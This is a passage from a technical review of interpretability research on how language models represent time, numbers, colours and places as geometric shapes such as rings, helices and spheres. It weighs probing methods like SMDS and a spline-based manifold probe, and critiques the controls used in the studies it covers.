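Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The first term is the prediction error, the second is the ridge penalty, and the third penalizes functions that bend sharply. The function f must have mean 0 and mean square 1, because otherwise the useless solution f = 0 would be optimal. Modell builds f from splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces.

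The method finds the most predictable function, then the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For fixed penalties, an eigenvalue problem gives all of these functions at once. A second regression then finds how far and in what direction the activation moves with each function. To estimate φ, the method multiplies each function by its direction and adds the results.

This second regression preserves proportions that SMDS discards. If dates lay on a thin ellipse, the first two functions would be close to a cosine and a sine, but one would have a long direction vector and the other a short one, so the estimated shape would remain a thin ellipse. In SMDS, W could stretch that ellipse into a circle.

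Modell tried the method on Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States, with half of each set kept for testing. The most predictable function of time was almost the year itself, but other functions were predictable too. After a rotation to make the functions easier to interpret, the top five roughly separated the decades, and the predictions explained between 34 and 44 per cent of the variance of each on the test set. For places, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude, and many of the 32 rotated functions picked out individual states.

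To test whether the model used the curve for time, Modell took the point on the curve for a chosen year, multiplied it by 100, added it to the activation at the end of a title, and asked the model for the release year. On 1,400 works, this shifted the answers towards the chosen year with some success. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had disappeared by layer 20.

The independence assumption is doubtful for this dataset. Musical genres change in popularity over time, for example, so a curve fitted to release years may partly trace the average change in genre. The assumption is more plausible for prompts with random names and actions, but it also requires the two dates not used in the SMDS labels to be unrelated to the labelled one. The printed `date` examples suggest that they are related, because the three dates lie close together.

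| | SMDS | Manifold Probe |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | Labels and a list of templates | Labels and a family of smooth functions |
| Data | At most 500 prompts per task in the main study | Perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models |
| Result | A score for each template | A curve or surface, and how predictable each function is |
| Proportions of the shape | W can change them | Estimated from the activations |
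| A shape nobody proposed | Can't find it | Can find it, if it is smooth |

With less data, Modell suggests reducing the activations by PCA first, though that risks discarding a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

For dates, the probe could test whether the year forms a loop. Splines on an open interval don't force 31 December to meet 1 January, so a small gap between the two ends of the curve would be evidence of a loop. Splines that repeat every year would close the gap regardless of the data.

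Modell also lists other methods that don't need a template. One fits a separate linear classifier to each small range of values, and another links neighbouring points into a graph and measures distances along it. Engels and colleagues looked for groups of related directions in a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many simple parts. Their search doesn't require labels for the concept.

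None of this solves the problem for concepts with only a few separate values, such as the seven weekdays. A smoothness penalty has little effect with so few values, and without it, affine independence makes every function of the day linearly predictable to some degree. The Manifold Probe would at least rank those functions by how well the activations predict them. Checking whether the top two put the days in calendar order again means comparing that order with the other 359 circular orders.

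## Shapes found for dates, times and durations

### The rings of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found the best-known shapes for time in language models without labels or templates. They used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They took existing autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 and trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24 of the open-weight model Mistral 7B.

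They reasoned that a ring would leave a recognizable trace in the dictionary. Two directions are enough to reach every point on a ring, but the training penalizes each direction in use. The autoencoder should therefore learn many directions around the ring, with neighbouring ones similar to each other. They searched for such groups in three steps:

1. Group the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity.
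2. Rebuild the activations using only one group's directions, skipping activations that use none of them.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations with PCA, or score them automatically for how hard they are to split into simpler features.

In GPT-2, this search found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a ring. In Mistral 7B, it found the weekdays and the months. The automatic score ranked GPT-2's weekdays 9th, its months 28th and its years 15th out of 1,000 groups, so it was useful for making a shortlist but not enough to identify the rings by itself.

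The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first mostly tracks how strongly the feature is active, so the full arrangement is more like a cone. Even when choosing the clearest of four views, a ring of seven unrelated days would be in calendar order by chance only about once in 90 tries, and a ring of twelve unrelated months only once in millions of tries.

Engels and colleagues also gave models date arithmetic prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations at the weekday or month formed a ring in the top two principal components at many layers, so no autoencoder was needed to find it. Llama 3 8B solved 143 of the 144 month problems. GPT-2 solved only 10 of them and 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as by guessing, so a model can evidently have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

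### What SMDS found for each concept

Tiblias and colleagues extended the search from weekdays and months to all 365 dates and several other kinds of time expression. The table gives the bootstrap scores at the last prompt token for the template that won each task overall. The tuned models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and gemma-2-2b. The base models are the untuned versions of the same models, except Llama-3.1-8B.

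| Concept | Winning template | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circular | 2.21–2.86 | 1.86–2.81 |
| Durations | Log-linear | 2.71–3.27 | 2.62–2.82 |
| Frequencies | Log-linear | 3.57–3.70 | 3.20–3.46 |
| Events, 1900–2000 | Semicircular | 1.87–2.07 | 0.67–1.59 |
| Seasons | Cluster | 6.42–7.96 | 6.62–7.94 |
| Phases of the day | Cluster | 6.54–8.42 | 6.79–8.37 |
| Clock times | Circular | 1.13–1.25 | 1.19–1.40 |

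**Dates.** The circle's lead over the semicircle is too small to establish that the year closes into a loop. Modell and colleagues' study of OpenAI text vectors provides better evidence. They linked each date to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. These distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted around the calendar. An open curve from January to December would give a correlation of only about 0.61, so the loop seems to close, at least in that model.

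**Durations and frequencies.** Frequencies fit their template better than any other ordered concept does. In gemma-2-2b-it, the stress of the logarithmic line is a quarter of the runner-up's. In the plot for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, expressions from "four times a week" to "four times a year" are roughly evenly spaced. Tiblias and colleagues see a superficial resemblance to the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, but the logarithmic spacing of their labels could explain this.

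**Twentieth-century events.** In the tuned models, the semicircle scores 0.16 to 0.22 higher than the straight line, but the two templates' chance levels differ by about the same amount. The scores therefore don't show a curve, although the PCA plots of years in GPT-2 do.

Modell and colleagues found that distances along GPT-2's curve didn't match differences in years, because recent years were further apart than early ones. They got a correlation of 0.99 after replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. The logarithmic templates in SMDS would miss this pattern. If the labels run upwards from 1900, taking their logarithm stretches the early years instead. Their poor results are therefore not evidence against a logarithmic scale that counts back from the present.

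For clock times, Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the expression token, but at the last prompt token the circle scores barely above chance. The expression token contains only the minutes, so attention heads must have copied the hour to it.

They suggest two reasons why the circle is missing later. Each prompt also states the current time in the same format, so the two kinds of clock time may interfere with each other, or the model may not store the time at the last prompt token. They may also have used the wrong label. The question asks who did something last, so the useful quantity is how long ago each activity took place, and a circle of clock times would be little help. Fitting the same activations with the hours elapsed as the label would test this.

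### The same dates under different questions

Tiblias and colleagues claim that models change the shape of a concept to suit the question. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, dates form a circle at the expression token. At the last prompt token, they still form a circle if the question is who did something first, but they form clusters if the question is who did it in spring or in a warm month. Tiblias and colleagues compare the first question to regression and the other two to classification, as if the model sorted the dates into the categories the question required.

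A simpler explanation for the clusters is that the question contains the category name. A season prompt ends with, for example, "the only person that took a bus in spring is". The right answer is the person with the spring date, so the label is always "spring" when the question contains "spring". An attention head at "is" could produce perfect clusters just by copying the previous word, even if the model didn't use any of the dates in the prompt. The same applies to "warm", "cold", "morning" and "evening".

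The scores fit this explanation. If the last prompt token contained only an evenly spread ring of dates, divided into four seasonal arcs, the cluster template would score about 1.8, because dates near the boundary between two seasons would lie close together. The actual scores are above 6.4, so the clusters must depend on something that changes much more sharply between seasons than the position in the year does. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has the highest season score in the bootstrap, although it answered no better than chance. Phases of the day form nearly perfect clusters at the same token where clock times have almost no structure.

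The model could also be sorting the dates by season. One way to find out would be to label each prompt with the season of the date for one of the two people the question doesn't name. If the prompts still clustered by season, the model would have had to get the seasons from the dates.

It is also unclear whether the ring disappears when the clusters form. SMDS finds only directions that fit the labels, so a ring of dates could remain alongside the clusters. Fitting the season prompts again with the day of the year as the label would test this.

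The circle for "who was first" doesn't have the problem of a named category, because nothing in that question hints at a date. But a line would suit the question better, and one would expect the dates to form a line if the model had reshaped them for this question.

### From the date to the end of the prompt

Tiblias and colleagues fitted every layer at the expression token, the last prompt token and the answer token, so they could follow a shape through the model. In the early layers, the shape fits well only at the expression token. In later layers, the fit there gets worse, while the same kind of shape develops at the other two tokens. The fit at those two tokens is never as good as the early fit at the expression token, possibly because they accumulate more information from the rest of the prompt.

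An attention head can copy a whole ring from one token to another with a linear map. The head applies the map to the activations of the tokens it attends to, then adds the result to the residual stream. If the map preserves the two directions in which the ring lies, the ring stays intact, though it may be stretched.

Tiblias and colleagues connect this to binding, the problem of how a model keeps track of which date belongs to which person. They think models do this by transferring entire feature manifolds between tokens. But the date prompts are weak evidence for this, because the three dates in a prompt can be close together. In the two date prompts they print as additional examples, the average of the three dates is only about 8 and 19 days later than the correct date. A head that blended the three dates without distinguishing the people would still produce a recognizable ring. Prompts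 with dates several months apart would be a better test, since a blend would then be far from the correct date.

A ring at a late token may also be built for the output rather than copied from an earlier token. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained circular probes on Llama-3.1-8B as it answered questions such as "what month is six months after August?". At the token for the starting month, they found a ring throughout the layers. At the final token, they could reliably find a ring only from about layers 22 to 25, and it represented the answer, February, instead of the starting month, August.

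### Start date and length together

In the duration prompts, an activity's end date is its start date plus its length. If a model placed start dates along one axis of a plane and lengths along another, the end date would correspond to a single direction in that plane, and later layers could read it with a linear map.

Tiblias and colleagues tested for such a plane by giving the linear template both numbers as a joint label. In the plot for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the first component follows the length and the second follows the day of the year.

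The true labels scored far higher than shuffled ones, but this control is weak because it shuffled whole labels, moving the start date and length together. The drop shows that the activations contain the start date or the length, but not necessarily both. Components normally come in order of size, so the length probably accounts for more of the ideal distances than the start date does. A map that recovered the length well and the start date badly could still get a respectable score. A stronger control would shuffle the start dates only among prompts with the same length.

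The plane also has an edge at New Year, so activities that begin on 30 December and 2 January lie almost a year apart. A cylinder, with start dates around its circumference and durations along its length, would avoid this, but Tiblias and colleagues tested only the plane.

### Agreement across models

For each concept in the table, the same template wins the bootstrap in all four tuned models. The least stable result is for clock times in Gemma, where the semicircle won under cross-validation and the circle won in the bootstrap. This disagreement isn't surprising, because the scores are so close to chance.

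The agreement extends across the 3B, 8B and 70B Llama models, but the larger models don't have tidier shapes. In cross-validation, season clusters scored 7.03 in the 3B model, 6.63 in the 8B model and 6.05 in the 70B model, so the largest model has about 2.7 times the stress of the smallest. The 4-bit quantization of the two larger models may have added noise. Their activations also have more entries, so the map has more weights and is harder to estimate from the same 500 prompts.

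The best shape is also mostly the same in the base models as in the tuned ones. The exception is twentieth-century events, for which the circle scores highest in base Llama (0.879) and base Gemma (0.842). But the circle scores at least as well with shuffled labels, so SMDS probably found nothing at that token. The logarithmic line fits durations and frequencies nearly as well in the base models, so the bootstrap scores reported by Tiblias and colleagues don't support their claim that tuning changed the best shape for these tasks too.

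The paper also reports that the date rings look tighter after tuning. The scores rise from 1.86 to 2.27 in Llama and from 2.52 to 2.86 in Qwen, but fall from 2.81 to 2.61 in Gemma.

Tiblias and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that language models converge on preferred ways to encode a concept. Part of the agreement could come from the experiment, which used the same prompts, labels and templates for every model, so a bias in any of these would affect all the models alike. The models also learned from similar text, which may be enough to produce similar shapes.

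### Why text produces these shapes

Modell and colleagues prove that if the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values falls as the distance between the values grows, then the length of any path along the feature manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept. A loop of dates can therefore bend a great deal and still space successive days equally along the curve. The theorem assumes this relationship between similarity and distance and does not explain why a model would learn it.

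Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to the company words keep. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn from a table whose entries are approximately

Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. The methods turn this table into coordinates by an eigendecomposition, much as SMDS does with a table made from a template.

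In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the time between them. A table of counts with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle a year, and plotting one wave against the other gives a ring. Weaker pairs complete two, three or more cycles a year.

Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with time. In that case, the wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to

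1/√(1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ measures how slowly the co-occurrence falls off. Whatever the value of σ, the twice-yearly wave is at least half as large as the yearly one. The theory therefore predicts a ring that weaves noticeably in the third and fourth dimensions, much like the rings that Modell and colleagues saw in three-dimensional plots.

Historical years have a first and a last value, so their waves don't join at the ends, and the top two components form an open arch. This matches the best-fitting semicircle found with SMDS for twentieth-century events. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes agreed well with those in word embeddings, larger text-embedding models and the internal activations of language models.

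The ring remains even after every co-occurrence between two months is deleted from the table. 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary still put the months in the right circular order. ("May" was left out because it has other meanings.) The months get their positions from their co-occurrences with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

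Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a ring of months in an even simpler system. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, ignoring word order, and trained a small network to compress these records and reconstruct them. "Christmas" lay in the direction of December on the ring. This overlap lets the network use one word to help reconstruct the other, since "Christmas" is more likely to appear in a passage that contains "December". When they gave the network more dimensions, so that it could compress its input less tightly, the ring disappeared and the months became perpendicular to one another, as the cluster template describes.

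Small networks trained only on modular addition develop circles of numbers even though every pair of numbers occurs together equally often. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the calculation, which needs the sine and cosine of each number. To tell them apart from circles that come from word statistics, they suggest checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrences in the training data, though they haven't yet tried this in a full language model.

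Fixed statistics about word pairs can't explain everything in a language model, because the model's activations depend on context. For example, Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the ring of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

If ordinary text is enough to produce a ring, finding one is little evidence of how a model calculates. Llama-3.1-8B has rings for months, weekdays and hours, but interventions by Feucht and colleagues indicate that it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The date ring in the SMDS study may be similar, since a ring is poorly suited to deciding who was first and the model could have inherited it from the words.

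An SMDS study could fit the same templates to word2vec vectors to measure how much of a shape comes from English itself. If the months fitted a circle as well there as in the language model, the circle would reflect English as much as the model.

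## Shapes reported for numbers, colours and places

Tiblias and colleagues applied SMDS only to time and the locations of cities. They didn't test plain numbers or colours, so the shapes reported for those come from other methods, such as PCA, circular probes and direct comparisons of distances. These methods measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement about the shape of numbers.

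### A compressed number line

SMDS has logarithmic templates partly because of a finding by AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They gave models prompts such as "12=12, 7=7, 95=95, 1003=", took the activation at the last equals sign and reduced it to one dimension with PCA. The numbers came from ranges around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020.

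A rank correlation, ρ, measured whether the numbers lay in order. A ratio, β, measured their spacing by comparing each gap between neighbouring groups with the gap before it. β is 1 on a logarithmic line, where all the gaps are equal, and 10 on an ordinary number line, where each gap is ten times the last. A control repeated the experiment with strings of random letters that took up as many tokens as the numbers.

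| Model | Numbers: ρ | Numbers: β | Letters: ρ | Letters: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

In five of the six models, the numbers lie nearly in order, and their spacing is much closer to logarithmic than to even. In Llama-3.1-8B, they hardly form a line.

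The spacing between these groups is hard to interpret because the number of digits also rises in equal steps from one power of ten to the next. A model that represented only a number's length would produce a β of about 1. In Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings lie almost as neatly in order of length as the numbers do, so length could account for much of the line. The letter strings are much less neatly ordered in LLaMA-2 and GPT-2, which makes a real representation of size more likely in those models.

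AlQuabeh and colleagues also tried PLS with the numbers themselves as the target. The compression then shrank or vanished, with β rising from 0.83 to 2.62 in LLaMA-2 and from 1.05 to about 15 in Mistral. They attribute this to PLS being fitted to the target. SMDS could distort the result in the same way, so a good score for the linear template on numbers wouldn't show that the model spaces them evenly.

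In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared raw distances between activations, without fitting a map first. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five carrier sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and compared the distances between the averages with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences in the logarithm explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance in the distances, while plain differences explained 14 to 32 per cent. Logarithmic differences fitted the distances better at all 16 of the later layers, both in this model and in Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also fitted better for durations and lengths.

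Cacioli also checked the number of digits, which accounted for 8 to 15 per cent of the variance, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for the logarithm. He attributes the compression to small numbers being far more common in text. In theories of perception, a system with limited capacity does best to give common values more room, which for frequencies like these produces a roughly logarithmic scale.

His study also shows how easily a probe can fit a few values. A ridge probe for the logarithm of the number had 4,096 weights and only 26 values to match, so its R² was exactly 1.0 at every layer. Cacioli recognized that he couldn't use this fit to choose a layer, and he used PCA to check the direction the probe had found.

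Of the 26 numbers, every one from 10 upwards except 15 is a multiple of ten, so the last digit hardly varies in that range. The experiment therefore could not have found a separate representation of the last digit, even if the model had a prominent one.

### Circles for digits, and a helix

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B adds several numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers differ from the right one in a single digit, and often not the last. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831. If it represented numbers as noisy positions on a line, its wrong answers would mostly be close to the right one.

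They trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000, and tested the probes on the other 200. The probes recovered every digit of 91 per cent of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, on average over the layers from the third onwards. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20 per cent, though it was higher in base 5. A single circular probe for the whole number recovered it less than 1 per cent of the time.

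The comparison between bases is convincing evidence that the activations encode decimal digits, but much weaker evidence that the digits form rings. There are only ten digits, and the 200 test numbers use the same ten, so the probes might do nearly as well with the digits placed around the ring in a scrambled order such as 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, provide better evidence of order. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves, to GPT-J's activations after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360. The main high-frequency waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. If the model's representations of the ten digits were unrelated, there would also be waves repeating every 2½ and 3⅓ numbers, about as strong as the others. If those two really are weaker, the digits have some cyclic structure.

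Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the waves with a straight line into what they call a generalized helix. It describes the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

That makes nine terms, but the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the "circle" with period 2 is two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

To test the helix, they replaced the activation for one number in an addition problem with the helix's approximation of it, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the corresponding answer. The helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activation, 6.13 for the top principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the helix probably leaves out some of the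 information about numbers in the activations.

They also ran two controls that the SMDS studies lack. In the first, which reassigned values, a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect on the answers. In the second, which held out whole values, numbers left out of the fit still fell in sensible places between their neighbours. The helix has therefore passed stricter tests than the circle of dates.

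In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers rather than their internal activations. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from the difference between the two numbers' logarithms and from their edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 100 and 200 are close because they differ in only one digit.

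The two distances together explained 73 per cent of the variance in the ratings. On its own, the logarithmic distance explained 61 per cent, and the edit distance 21 per cent. The edit distance's share rose to 31 per cent when the prompt presented the numbers as text strings and fell to 16 per cent when it presented them as integers.

This study makes little use of multi-dimensional scaling (MDS). Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict both distances from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then used MDS to map the predictions. The probes read the last token of a prompt that contains both numbers, so they recover the result of a comparison and show little about where the model places each number by itself.

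### How the number shapes can coexist

An activation has thousands of dimensions, so a model can keep the size of a number in one set of directions and its digits in others. If those sets are perpendicular, their squared distances simply add up:

d² = d²(size) + d²(last digit) + d²(tens digit) + …

The method affects which part of a number's representation a researcher finds. Numbers spread over many powers of ten differ mostly in size, so PCA finds a line. A circular probe for the last digit detects it even if the digit accounts for very little of the variance. Levy and Geva accept that other representations of number may exist alongside the digits.

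Some of the accounts also overlap. The helix's circle with period 10 is the same as the circle of last digits. For numbers of the same length, edit distance is close to the number of digits that differ, which is the distance that representing each digit separately would produce.

The straight part of the helix is harder to reconcile with the compressed line. In GPT-J, the first principal component for the numbers 0 to 99 is roughly linear, whereas on a logarithmic line the numbers 1 to 10 would take up half the length. Cacioli argues that a logarithmic curve looks straight over a short enough range, but 1 to 99 is not a short range. One possible explanation is that the model has a separate, fairly even scale for each number of digits, since Kantamneni and Tegmark report a sharp break at 100 when they included three-digit numbers. If those scales were about equally long, numbers sampled around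 powers of ten would look logarithmic. The studies also used different models, layers and prompts, so there may be no single explanation.

SMDS could test several of these ideas with suitable labels:

| Question | Numbers | Templates to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Is size logarithmic or even? | 100 to 999, so that length is constant | Log-linear and linear |
| Do last digits form a ring? | 0 to 999 | Circle of last digits in the usual order and in scrambled orders |
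| Is there a ring of tens digits, or one with period 100? | 0 to 99 | Circle of tens digits and circle of the whole number |
| Are digits separate categories? | 0 to 999, written with three digits | Square root of the number of digits that differ |

The first comparison is the most useful, because its templates place numbers very differently. The midpoint between 100 and 999 is about 550 on an even scale and about 316 on a logarithmic one. In the third comparison, 39 and 40 are almost at the same point on the circle with period 100. They are a tenth of a turn apart on the circle of tens digits, where 30 and 39 coincide.

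The last template needs the square root. Without it, the numbers 00, 01, 11 and 10 would have the same distances as the four seasons on the discrete circle, which no four points in Euclidean space can have. The template also needs 27 dimensions, nine for each digit, so the usual three would be too few.

Several of these templates could score highly without contradiction, because W can use a different part of the activation for each. Finding the largest part would require comparing raw distances, as Cacioli did, using numbers whose last digits vary.

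### Colour words

The usual reference for colour is CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. One axis is lightness, and the other two run from green to red and from blue to yellow. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text recover part of this arrangement, as Igali and Shamoi (2026) describe in *Beyond Color Geometry*.

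In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, one of which also takes images. They used 8,521 plain colour descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", 21,364 more fanciful ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night", and a third set of 122 standard colour chips. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each description. At each layer, they then compared the pattern of similarities among the colours with the pattern in CIELAB, on a scale where 1 means the two patterns match.

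The match was weak, mostly between 0 and 0.2, and by the last layer it had dropped by about 80 per cent on the two sets of descriptions. In random samples of 122 plain English descriptions, it peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 and ended between 0.08 and 0.17.

Loyola and colleagues say the match is strongest in the early to intermediate layers, but in those samples it peaked very early, at layer 0 for Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Layer 0 holds the embeddings, before the model has computed anything, so the activation for "dark green" there is just an average of word vectors. It resembles the activation for "light green" because both names contain "green", which people use for similar colours.

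Their own breakdown fits this explanation. English descriptions containing a basic colour word peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while the rest peaked at 0.07 to 0.10. Agreement between languages was 0.56 to 0.71 in layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last layer, far higher than their agreement with CIELAB.

This modestly supports clusters around colour words. It isn't evidence for or against a circle of hues, because the comparison treats all three dimensions of CIELAB together. Loyola and colleagues also trained probes to separate warm colours from cool ones, which reached 96.7 per cent accuracy in Mistral. They describe this as a test of circular structure, but such a probe needs only one direction and would work just as well on two clusters. A proper test would use the hue angle as the label and hold out whole ranges of hue, such as everything between yellow and green.

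### Colours in images

The evidence for a circle comes from models that take images as well as text. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, made pictures of a single coloured shape in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel that computer graphics programs use. They averaged the activations for each hue in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Under PCA, the averages formed an uneven closed loop, with the hues people call green bunched tightly together. The three models' patterns of similarity were closely correlated, at 0.93 to 0.98.

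The loop is less surprising given that the 100 hues already form a closed loop in the pixel values, and any network that responds smoothly to its input will turn one loop into another. A text model's input has no such loop, since it contains only words like "red" and "purple".

Savietto and colleagues suggest that the colours bunch because the words of the language model have warped them, though they leave open other causes. They don't rule out the simpler possibility that the bunching comes from the graphics wheel, whose hues aren't evenly spaced to the human eye. A wide arc of it looks much the same shade of green. Testing hues evenly spaced in CIELAB would show whether any bunching remains.

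The uneven distances are related to the models' behaviour. When the models had to pick the colour most similar to a target, their confidence correlated with the similarity between activations at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around the wheel. Savietto and colleagues also swapped one colour for another inside the models, so that Qwen described a red rose as blue, and this worked in 85 to 96 per cent of trials. They used six separate colours, so the result is evidence for six usable directions but doesn't test the loop between them.

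On balance, these models seem to arrange colours in a circle with something like clusters along it. The circular template would probably score well, with the clusters showing up only as a slightly worse fit. Igali and Shamoi separate the two by measuring how well a model matches human colour categories after removing the part that CIELAB distances already explain. Across eleven image encoders, the remaining match ranged from about zero to 0.47, while simpler measures of clustering hardly differed between encoders. The same correction would be useful for colour words.

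### Cities on a globe

Tiblias and colleagues again used prompts about three people for the cities experiment. In one prompt, Luke lives in Boston, William in Toronto and Michael in Cancún, and the model has to name the person closest to Luke. They made 2,000 such prompts, with cities spread as evenly as possible over the map, and used latitude and longitude as the label.

They compared four templates at the token for the city of the person in the question, which is Boston in this example. The plane treats latitude and longitude as a flat map, which puts Alaska far from Siberia. The cylinder joins the map's left and right edges. The sphere uses the straight-line distance through the globe, and the geodesic template uses the shortest route over the surface.

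| Model | Sphere | Geodesic | Range for plane and cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.285 | 2.118 | 1.931–2.071 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.135 | 1.975 | 1.768–1.906 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.248 | 2.073 | 1.947–2.070 |

The sphere fits best in all three models, with about 15 per cent less stress than the next-best shape. However, the main alternatives were weak comparisons.

Much like the discrete circle, the geodesic template has a built-in error, because no set of points in ordinary space has exactly the distances it specifies. If the cities were spread evenly over the globe, classical MDS would also place them on a sphere, but a larger one. Activations that matched those positions exactly would still have a stress of about 0.027. The measured gap in stress between the two templates is only about 0.02, so the geodesic template's own error is enough to explain it.

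The sphere has a built-in advantage over the plane. The method used earlier for chance levels gives about 1.5 for random points on a sphere and about 0.7 for random points on a flat map of the world. The other two estimates of this advantage also put the sphere 0.6 to 0.8 ahead, but its actual lead is at most 0.37. These baselines are rough because real cities are concentrated on land. Scores with shuffled labels would be a better baseline, but Tiblias and colleagues report those only for the time tasks.

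The models also chose correctly between two names 49 to 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Their low accuracy doesn't affect the activation at "Boston", which the model computes before it reaches the question, but it means the experiment can't link the sphere to any ability to judge distance.

The scores establish that these activations contain a good deal of information about where cities are. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had already shown this with a flat map in 2023.

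### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found a sphere using a different method. They put each of 188 night-sky objects (85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Andromeda Galaxy) into 25 unfinished sentences about its neighbours, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activation at the last token. They used seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

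For each layer, they reduced the activations to the top principal components, usually eight, and fitted a linear map from these components to the objects' positions on a sphere. They predicted each object's position using a map fitted to the other objects. In six of the seven models, the best layers explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. A random guess would typically be 90 degrees off, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

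This design addresses the main weakness of SMDS on small sets of values. With eight components and 187 objects to fit, the map cannot put each object wherever the template requires. Every test object is also a value that was not used to fit the map.

This is still a fairly easy held-out value test. When Betelgeuse is left out, Rigel and the constellation Orion are still in the training data, so the map can place Betelgeuse next to them. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a harder test, like leaving out whole months for dates.

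The sentences may also help to create the shape. They prompt the model for a neighbour, so two nearby stars will often have the same continuation, and activations at the last token tend to be similar when the next words are similar. With general sentences, such as ones about an object's age or temperature, the sphere disappeared from the top eight components and was weak even in the top 32. The models may therefore form the sphere only when the text is about position.

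Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested the sphere against a flat map. Squared distances add up across perpendicular coordinates, so they used a regression to estimate how much each coordinate of the sphere and of the map contributed to the distances between objects. They set aside the height coordinate because it is nearly the same for both. The flat map differs from the sphere in its east–west coordinate, which jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. This coordinate's contribution was zero or negative, while the sphere's other two coordinates contributed strongly. They did not test a cylinder, which differs from a sphere mainly near the poles.

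The sphere was much harder to find in gpt-oss-120b than in the other models. Yet when asked for coordinates, gpt-oss-120b placed over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree. The other models that reason before answering were similarly accurate, while the sphere in their activations had errors of 12 to 21 degrees. These models therefore probably don't use the sphere to recall coordinates.

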